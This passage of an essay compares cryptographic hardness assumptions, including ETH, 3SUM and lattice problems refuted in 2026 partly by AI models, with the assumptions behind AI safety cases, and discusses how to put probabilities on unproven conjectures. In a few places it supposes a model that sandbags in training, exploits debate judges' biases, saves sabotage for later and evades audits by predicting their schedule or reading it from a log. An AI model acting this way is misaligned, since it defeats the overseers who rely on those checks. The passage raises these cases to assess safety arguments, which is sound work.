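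The no-coincidence conjecture is simple and doesn't mention neural networks, but a public challenge couldn't refute it. The conjecture is that some program V can recognise explanations for all zero-avoiding circuits, so a critic must show that every possible V fails. Neyman points out that a proof could do this without exhibiting any particular circuit. If ARC proposed a specific V, a challenge could test half the claim, and a critic would win by finding advice that made V accept well over 1% of random circuits. The other half is that V accepts every zero-avoiding circuit when given the right advice. A counterexample would be a zero-avoiding circuit for which no advice worked, but there is no known efficient way to check that a circuit is zero-avoiding or that no advice works for it.

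The evidence for the conjecture does include a more ordinary cryptographic claim, that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. People could refute this claim by telling the two apart. Hilton, also of ARC, says they would probably have to abandon the conjecture if a very weak consequence of the claim turned out to be false.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also says it is "not wedded" to the conjecture's wording and would revise it if a trick made it trivially true. This is reasonable for a young conjecture, but it recreates the incentive problem that Koblitz and Menezes describe, since an outsider who settles the current version may find that ARC has replaced it. Outsiders have done some work on the conjecture, including *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates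 that one to ten people work full-time on the whole agenda. By comparison, cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to their main preprint server in 2018.

If an assumption with a good grade is false, people have a reasonable chance of finding out, but the grade doesn't make the assumption likely to be true. For example, the exploration guarantee does fairly well in the table even though there is no strong evidence for it.

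### Where the comparison breaks down

A hardness assumption is about all algorithms, including ones that nobody has invented. Apart from the no-coincidence conjecture, the alignment assumptions in the table are largely about particular systems and the people who judge them. This helps in one respect, because an assumption can hold for the developer's model even if it fails for others. For example, the assumption might be that the model does not avoid strategies that would be rewarded. A developer who finds that the model does avoid them can try to retrain it, but nobody can make factoring harder.

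Everyone who has tried and failed to factor large numbers since the 1970s has added a little to the case for RSA. Evidence about a model doesn't build up in the same way, because tests of the model go out of date when it changes.

Cryptographers can also add a safety margin. If a reduction is loose or an attack improves somewhat, they can often use longer keys, as in the RSA example. Debate has a few similar settings, such as the number of debates a paper must pass. But if the judges share a bias, extra debates will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

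A hash function turns long messages into short numbers, so some pairs of messages must share a hash. Canetti observes that for any given hash function, there is therefore a short program that prints such a pair. The assumption that no feasible program can find one is false, strictly speaking. Users are protected because no human knows the program, and Canetti says the honest course is to reduce security to "human ignorance". Human ignorance isn't enough for the exploration guarantee. If the model knows a rewarding strategy that no researcher has thought of, the assumption is already false, even if every human who attempts the challenge fails.

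## What became of widely trusted hardness assumptions

The main evidence for most hardness assumptions is that capable people have tried to refute them and failed. That evidence has misled theorists several times, and in 2026 AI models refuted assumptions that theorists had relied on for decades. Some of the new results greatly reduced the computation needed to break keys, while others matter only for inputs too large for any computer to store.

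### Failures before 2026

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes. It relied on the difficulty of the knapsack problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. A fast method that worked for every list would prove that P equals NP, and none is known. But the scheme used only lists with a hidden pattern, which the key's owner needed to decrypt messages, so its security depended on the narrower assumption that the problem was hard for those lists. That assumption failed in 1982, when Adi Shamir found a fast way to solve them.

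Other schemes rely on the discrete logarithm problem, recovering x from g and gˣ in a finite number system. In 2013 Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé announced a much faster algorithm for a family of these systems called fields of small characteristic. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n) for a problem of size n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. An early analysis concluded that the new methods did not affect one elliptic curve that people had expected to take about 2¹²⁸ steps to attack. In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel improved the methods and cut the estimate for that curve to about 2⁵⁹ steps.

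Two failures in 2022 were more sudden. Rainbow, a signature scheme, and SIKE, an encryption scheme, were candidates in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to find cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) recounts that one attack recovered a Rainbow secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Another broke the smallest version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core. NIST had selected SIKE for the competition's fourth round a few weeks earlier.

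### How often new schemes failed

Individual cases don't show how common failure is, so Bernstein counted the broken schemes among all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017. A scheme counts as broken if someone has publicly shown that breaking its smallest proposed version is easier than finding an AES-128 key by trying every possibility. Bernstein counted unclear cases as unbroken, so the resulting rates are minimums.

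| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Schemes that survived about a year of public attack did better, but a quarter of them still failed within the next five years. The schemes NIST chose failed more often than the pool it chose from. If NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, and each scheme failed independently, the chance of a result this bad would have been less than 1%. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes may be weaker. Alternatively, NIST's endorsement may have attracted more attackers, in which case some of the rejected schemes probably have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

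Bernstein points out that the failures were not independent. Four of the ten broken second-round choices used the same kind of code and were broken by the same attack, and two others were closely related to each other. Counting each attack once leaves six failures, which makes the gap between 25% and 36% weak evidence about NIST's judgement. The rates also describe new schemes, many of which relied on an assumption that few people had studied, so they don't carry over directly to a problem as old as factoring.

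### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It was a candidate in a second NIST competition, for additional signature schemes, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when the agency advanced nine candidates to the third round on 14 May 2026. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) notes that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine.

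Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the next day the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

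The new attack still takes exponential time, so it would not refute an asymptotic claim that HAWK is exponentially hard to break. The larger versions are also still impractical to attack. But the attack lowered the concrete security estimate, so users would need keys twice as large for the same security. Anthropic says that this removes many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not work on the lattice schemes that NIST had already chosen, because they rest on different assumptions.

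The same project improved the best attack on a weakened AES-128, with seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so it is useful only for judging the full cipher's security margin.

Concrete estimates can also shift without any new mathematics. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that AI coding agents helped factor an 862-bit RSA number and, sixteen days later, an 896-bit one. The agents had rewritten an existing algorithm to run on many graphics processors. The RSA keys that protect real systems usually have at least 2,048 bits.

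### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) mainly to prove that other problems are hard, rather than to protect data. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer steps, but Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured in 1999 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

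On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c, but it does so very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of n only at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables.

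The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and found that its better algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything other than try every assignment.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how many variables a formula needs before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best existing methods. For general formulas the number was about 2^(2.2 trillion), which Majdoddin's improvements reduced to 2^(8.6 billion). Better constants could lower this further, but Majdoddin proved that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid, whatever its constants, can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about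 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea.

The refutation does not affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It also gives no new speed-up for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow notes that extending the speed-up to every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, far fewer than the new result achieves.

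Simpler proofs followed within days. By late November, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted *An elementary refutation of ETH*, an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They developed the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. Theorists had therefore missed a fairly short refutation for 27 years.

### What happened to results that assumed ETH

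Hundreds or perhaps thousands of published theorems begin "assuming ETH". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive with a small loss if they assume an older conjecture instead, although a *WIRED* headline declared decades of research irrelevant. The older conjecture is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It says that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms don't refute SH, because for large n their exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n but larger than n^c for every constant c < 1.

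One example is the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. ETH ruled out any algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than n. SH still rules out 2^(n^0.99). The failed claim concerns running times in the narrow gap between these two bounds. Theorems that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent lose more, because SH is too coarse to separate running times that differ only by such factors.

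Within that gap, the old conclusions were sometimes false as well as unproven. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists the point-choosing problem just described among those that now have subexponential algorithms. Another example is Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k. Others then proved that, assuming ETH, no such algorithm exists. ETH's failure reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) settled it by showing how to convert a fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast one for Cluster Editing. For years, the impossibility result had given anyone who trusted it a reason not to look for such an algorithm.

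Nobody knows whether a third group of lower bounds is true. Their proofs no longer hold, but nobody has shown the bounds to be false. Some problems require the chosen points to form a connected network, and the natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT uses on the order of n log n variables. At that size, the new algorithm no longer runs in subexponential time.

Theorists have tried to repair the losses in different ways. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives lower bounds from an assumption that ETH implies and that may well be true even if ETH is false. Szeider proposes adopting one of the lost lower bounds, about finding groups of linked points in a grid, as a new hypothesis. This is open about what remains unproven, but it assumes what theorists used to derive, which is a much weaker foundation by Goldwasser and Kalai's standard.

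### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

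Claude found an algorithm that lowers both. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens it, reaching n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP, and Claude verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n² for a list of a billion numbers, and it falls to half of n² only when the list has 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

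Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had drafted a post two years earlier about why people believed these conjectures. He published it unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that "lots of people have worked on 3SUM" without success. Second, he regretted that there was no theorem tying 3SUM to a huge class of other problems, as the Cook–Levin theorem ties satisfiability to all of NP, and third, he gave his own opinion. The failed attempts had included some very close ones by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried approaches like Claude's with other algebraic identities.

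The 3SUM and APSP conjectures also failed together. Researchers had proved that a certain problem about triangles in sparse networks must be hard if either 3SUM or APSP is hard. Because only one of the two conjectures had to be true, many people came to see the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of that problem, and the same proofs turn it into faster algorithms for both 3SUM and APSP. Several related hypotheses failed as well. The apparent safety of relying on two conjectures depended on their not sharing a weakness.

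Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a great success for their field, because its reductions spread one speed-up to many problems. That is reasonable for people who want faster algorithms, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the problems being hard. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had found a different fast algorithm, described in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They also refuted the corresponding conjecture about whether k numbers add up to zero, for every odd k.

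### Module lattices

The lattice result is more directly relevant to security. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes the schemes faster and more compact. That structure has a degree n, the size of each structured block, and a rank k, the number of blocks.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shared with cryptographers a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which a group of cryptographers published on 30 November, gives its running time as

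n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), the same quasi-polynomial growth as in the discrete logarithm case. A textbook definition of security survives, because it rules out only polynomial-time attacks. But if engineers scaled up these systems by raising n, security against quantum computers would grow far more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

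The review group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest standard versions, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. Putting ML-KEM's n = 256 into the formula gives an alarmingly low 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, but this figure is misleading because it treats poly(k) and every hidden constant as 1.

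The attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that standardised lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. He advises existing users to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys is the greater risk.

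Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on those that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Other recent work has used OpenAI's refutation of ETH to obtain slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices, so a result about 3-SAT already affects cryptography, at least in theory.

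The estimates describe the attack as of early December 2026. The 2013 discrete logarithm algorithm also looked harmless to one elliptic curve at first, but within about a year the estimated number of steps needed to attack that curve had dropped from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁵⁹. The review group expects the lattice attack to improve too, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break, and an attacker would still need a large quantum computer.

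### Weaknesses without names

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have not published the methods, the exact dates or the names of the affected algorithms. Both now plan to switch to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before.

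Only six weeks earlier, Birch had written that nothing in widespread use had been broken, but he had also asked why a company that could break an important protocol would tell anyone. The public list of failed assumptions is therefore incomplete, much as Bernstein's counts were minimums. For now, someone whose safety case relies on older cryptography may have no way to find out whether its assumption is affected.

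### Assumptions that turned out to be true

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a fixed number. Number theorists had been proving theorems "assuming GRH" for about a century.

One of them concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test runs a quick check on a number N, using one small number after another as a base. A prime passes every check. If GRH is true, every composite N fails with some base no larger than

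2(ln N)²,

a limit that Eric Bach established later. For a number the size of RSA-2048, that means about four million checks. Until November it was conceivable that some composite number would pass them all. Now it is impossible, and nobody had to change a line of the program.

Proving the assumption behind Miller's test would have little practical benefit. A slower test from 2002 needs no unproven assumption, and most software uses a few dozen random bases, which already makes the chance of error negligible. A proof would also remove only that assumption, and would not fix a faulty program for the test.

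Gasarch adds that the Unique Games Conjecture, on which many results about approximate solutions depend, has also been proved. Experts had long been divided about it but widely believed ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and APSP, so ranking the four by expert agreement would have put the true one last.

### Four kinds of failure

A solid assumption does not help if the proof that uses it is wrong. OCB2 uses a cipher such as AES to encrypt messages and detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that anyone who could forge a message could also break the cipher, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages easily. Their attack exposed an error in the proof that readers had missed for 14 years, and it did not depend on any new weakness in the cipher.

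The table separates this from the other ways in which a conditional guarantee has failed.

| What was wrong | Examples | Effect on an argument that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption is false asymptotically, with no practical effect at sizes in use | ETH, 3SUM, APSP | Asymptotic theorems lose their proofs. Estimates for a particular size keep whatever separate support they had. |
| The assumption is false at sizes in use | SIKE, Rainbow, the smallest version of HAWK | The guarantee gives no protection at that size. Larger keys may restore it, at a cost. |
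| The assumption holds, but the model omits something | The WPA2 handshake | The theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover the real system. |
| The proof is wrong | OCB2 | The assumption no longer supports the conclusion, which may be true or false. |

Module lattices don't fit neatly into the first row, because the attack refutes a belief about how fast security grows but not the usual textbook assumption. HAWK is similar, except that the concrete estimate also changed. If a safety case says only "this problem is hard", readers can't tell which of these events would affect it.

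In the earlier research-agent example, if someone refutes the generator's security only for astronomically long keys, the agent still can't predict the secret audits. But the developer loses the asymptotic theorem and has to rely on an estimate of how much computation an attack would take at the key length in use. If the generator is predictable at that length, the developer's confidence falls from an illustrative 97% to 37%.

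Confidence falls just as far if the generator is sound but the agent can read the audit schedule in a log file. The developer would then have to move the log, because a better generator would not help. If the proof that the generator is secure contains an error, the audits may still be working perfectly, but the 97% figure loses part of its basis until the developer has either a corrected proof or direct evidence that known attacks fail.

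## Putting a probability on an unproven assumption

In 1999 physicists analysed whether a new particle collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the chance below two in a billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

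The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the Earth having been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years.

A calculated risk is the risk if the argument is sound. The overall risk is

P(harm) = P(harm given sound) × P(sound) + P(harm given unsound) × P(unsound).

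Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A flaw can also mean that the risk was lower than reported. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected figure for the collider was below one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

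### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer relies on a debate safety case and holds the following credences, all of them invented.

| Assumption | Credence |
|---|---|
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | 90% |
| The model has not avoided rewarding strategies | 80% |
| Judges make few systematic errors | 85% |
| Continued training keeps up with changes in the work | 95% |

If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 58%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. It can't exceed 80% because the second assumption has only an 80% chance of holding. It can't be below 50% because the four chances of failure add up to 10 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 50 percentage points, and it is exactly 50% only if no two assumptions ever fail together.

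The chance that all of these assumptions hold is probably above 58%, because one cause could break several of them. For example, a model that wanted to sabotage research might hold back in training, exploit the judges' biases and save its bad actions for a moment when a few would be enough. If failures tend to happen together, it is more likely that nothing fails, but the failures that do happen are likely to be worse.

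Now suppose the chance of harm is 0.01% if all four assumptions hold and 5% otherwise. With independence, the total is

0.58 × 0.01% + 0.42 × 5% ≈ 2.1%.

The proved bound contributes less than 0.01 percentage points of this total, so a better theorem that reduced the bound to zero would still leave the total at 2.1%. The next table shows how the total changes with the two figures that don't come from the theorem.

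| Chance that all four hold | Harm otherwise 0.1% | Harm otherwise 5% | Harm otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 58% | 0.05% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |

Uncertainty about the probability of harm if the argument fails can change the answer by a factor of several hundred, compared with two or three for uncertainty about dependence. Ord and colleagues consider that probability the hardest number to estimate. A developer can lower it with safeguards that don't rely on the same assumptions.

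The chance that the argument is sound is also lower than the chance that all four assumptions hold. Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong: an inadequate background theory, an inadequate model and a mistaken calculation. In March 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The designers understood the physics, but a list of their assumptions would probably not have included the missing reaction. If the debate developer allows 5% for an omission of this kind or an error in the proof, the 58% drops to 55%.

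### What the probability of a mathematical statement means

It is less obvious what a 70% chance means for a conjecture than for rain, because the conjecture is already true or false, while the rain could go either way.

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, Barak describes a network of n people with one largest group, of size n^0.49, whose members all know one another. The connections in the network fully determine whether person 17 belongs to that group, but for a large network nobody knows a feasible way to compute the answer. With a million people, the group has about 870 members, so a reasonable first guess at the probability that person 17 belongs is 0.09%. This probability describes what someone with limited computing power is justified in expecting.

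Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof, so it can't express uncertainty about an unproven mathematical statement. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a replacement based on an imaginary market, where a share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the statement's probability. An algorithm sets new prices every day, and the traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. The prices are reasonable if no trader who risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits.

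Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices for bets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. For instance, if nobody can efficiently find a pattern in the far digits of π, the price of a bet that "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. If it settled anywhere else, a simple trading strategy could profit forever. The prices of bets on provable statements approach $1.

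This makes it coherent to be 70% sure of a conjecture, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 70% and 95%. The algorithm is far too slow to run, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, over many statements, so it could assign 95% to a particular false conjecture for decades. A developer therefore needs another basis for choosing a probability.

### Opinion polls and expert judgement

In a post on Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch wrote that his old reasons for believing ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and APSP were mostly other people's failed attempts and his own opinion. He gave the same two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. Three of the four claims turned out to be false and the other is still open, so neither reason distinguished true claims from false ones. He also had a reason for believing P ≠ NP that he found more compelling, which was that a fast algorithm for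 satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP.

Gasarch has also polled theorists on P versus NP three times, most recently for *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). The share who said that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, although Gasarch saw little or no progress on the problem. Much of the rise came from the disappearance of "don't know", which 22% had answered in 2002. The 2019 poll was an online form that left little room for such answers. Among people who picked a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87% in the first poll, 91% in the second and 88% in the third.

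A poll also doesn't measure how confident each voter is. In the 2019 poll, 99% of the people Gasarch counted as experts said P ≠ NP, but they could have been 99.9% sure or 60% sure. Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, put the probability that P = NP at 20% in a 2018 paper. Lance Fortnow, in *NP is Hard* (2018), called that "nearly 20% too high". Both would vote for P ≠ NP, but their probabilities differ by nearly 20 percentage points, which is more than any safety threshold could allow.

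The experts were far more divided on factoring. In 2019, 31% thought that a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, 62% thought none does, and neither side was confident. Such an algorithm might be too slow to threaten real keys, but this is still a surprising amount of doubt about one of cryptography's most widely used assumptions.

Gasarch didn't ask about ETH. One respondent, Paul Beame, told him that he should, and that a stronger version, SETH, could plausibly be false even if P ≠ NP. Fortnow had been less worried. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. The 2026 refutation disproved both ETH and SETH about ten years later.

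Experts' predictions of when a conjecture will be proved may deserve less trust than their judgments of whether it is true. Gasarch recounts his own forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months.

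### Years survived

Laplace's rule of succession can turn the number of years a conjecture has survived into a probability. The rule is for trials about which we know nothing except their results. After n failures in a row, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Here each year is a trial, and a refutation counts as a success. ETH had survived 27 years by 2026, so the rule gave it about a 3% chance of being refuted in the following year.

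The result depends on what counts as a trial. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the same rule to estimate when researchers would build human-level AI, and counted trials in years, researcher-years and computing power. Its central estimate was 8%, but other choices that its author found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. If a trial is a fixed amount of research effort, and AI puts as much effort into a conjecture in one year as people did in the previous 27, the 3% estimate rises to 49%.

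Laplace's rule also can't give the probability that a conjecture is true, because it implies that enough trials will eventually refute any conjecture. Estimating that probability requires a starting credence. Suppose someone had a 50% credence in ETH in 1999 and used the rule to estimate how long it would survive if it were false. A false conjecture would have a 1 in 28 chance of surviving 27 years, so ETH's survival to 2026 would have raised this person's credence to 97%.

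The calculation treats each year as an independent trial, but a research community tends to try variations on the methods it already knows. The elementary refutation shows that theorists could have disproved ETH in 18 pages. Their long failure to do so was evidence that their usual methods would not refute it, but much weaker evidence that no method would.

AI now searches for refutations too. People's past failure to refute a conjecture is still good evidence about what people will find unaided, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model will find, especially for an assumption that a safety case needs to hold against a model. Developers who rely on an old conjecture should ask whether current AI has tried to refute it, and with what result. For most conjectures they can't find out, because AI companies announce their successes and seldom publish a list of what their models attempted.

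Fortnow is the best-known defender of the older evidence. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still thought that P versus NP needed techniques AI wouldn't come up with on its own. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he compared using language models on the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months. If so, anyone confident that AI will fail should be just as confident that people would fail for centuries.

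The two were arguing about when a proof will arrive, but Patrick's test also applies to hardness assumptions. We may now need as much confidence to rely on a problem staying hard for the next two years as we once needed for several centuries. Gasarch has adjusted his standard, partly as a joke. After OpenAI cut the exponent for multiplying matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25, he wrote in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) that if nobody improved on 2.25 within 23 days, he would believe it was the best possible.

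### Failure rates of similar claims

Another approach is to count how many similar claims have failed, but the result depends largely on which claims are included. Ord and colleagues used retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific papers are badly wrong. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, because a flawed paper may never be retracted. Bernstein's count of new cryptographic schemes, by contrast, gave a failure rate of 48%.

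Lists of famous surprises are a poor guide to how likely a conjecture is to be false. Fortnow objected in 2018 that people who cite them to cast doubt on P ≠ NP ignore that the great majority of theorems came out as expected, which is like expecting to win the lottery because other people have. The same objection applies to anyone who infers from what happened in 2026 that most trusted conjectures are false, since the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true.

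The record of hardness assumptions has a further bias. One fast algorithm is enough to refute such an assumption, but proving it means ruling out every possible algorithm, which nobody knows how to do for the important cases. Nearly all the settled assumptions will therefore be false, even if most hardness assumptions are true. The Unique Games Conjecture was different because it said only that a certain problem is at least as hard as those in NP, which a reduction can prove. A fair count has to include the assumptions that are still open. Bernstein's count does, because he started from every complete submission to a competition.

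Assumptions about AI models have no good reference class yet. Nobody has compiled a list of, say, fifty trained models whose developers assumed that the model had not avoided rewarding strategies, along with whether each assumption turned out to be true. Until someone does, a developer who assigns 80% to that assumption is mostly judging how similar the model is to a few that researchers have studied.

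### Structural reasons

The last source of confidence is an argument for why the claim should be true. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP because an efficient algorithm would have to find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack every time, though he admits that this is not a proof. Gasarch believes it because tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to satisfiability, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would solve them all. This strengthens the evidence from failed attempts, because researchers in many fields have been working on the same question without necessarily knowing it. The corresponding groups for 3SUM and APSP had only 15 to 20 problems each.

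Some structural reasons are closer to aesthetic preferences. Gasarch describes a habit of believing that a result is optimal when the number in it is "pretty". The best known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps, which looked optimal. OpenAI then found one that takes n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ was originally 2⁻⁸², and others have since raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴. The improvement is useless in practice, but it shows that n log n is not optimal.

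A neat fit with other results is better evidence than a pretty number, but ETH had that too. It implied that the obvious method of searching a network for k people who all know one another was essentially the best possible, along with many similar results. These results fitted ETH because researchers had derived them from it. A structural reason is stronger evidence if its support doesn't come from the conjecture itself. Gasarch's point about equivalent problems has such independent support, since researchers had attacked many of those problems for their own sake.

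A developer has little besides structural reasons for assigning probabilities to the debate assumptions. The developer can reasonably argue that random mistakes by judges will average out, but has no comparable argument that a capable model will reveal its best strategies in training. The probability assigned to the second assumption should therefore be lower, or at least much less certain.

### Conservative bounds from limited tests

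For claims about a particular system, tests provide evidence that polls and history can't. Reliability engineers can use test results in a way that requires very few opinions from the assessor. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out a formal basis for making conservative claims this way in 2011, and researchers are still extending it, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

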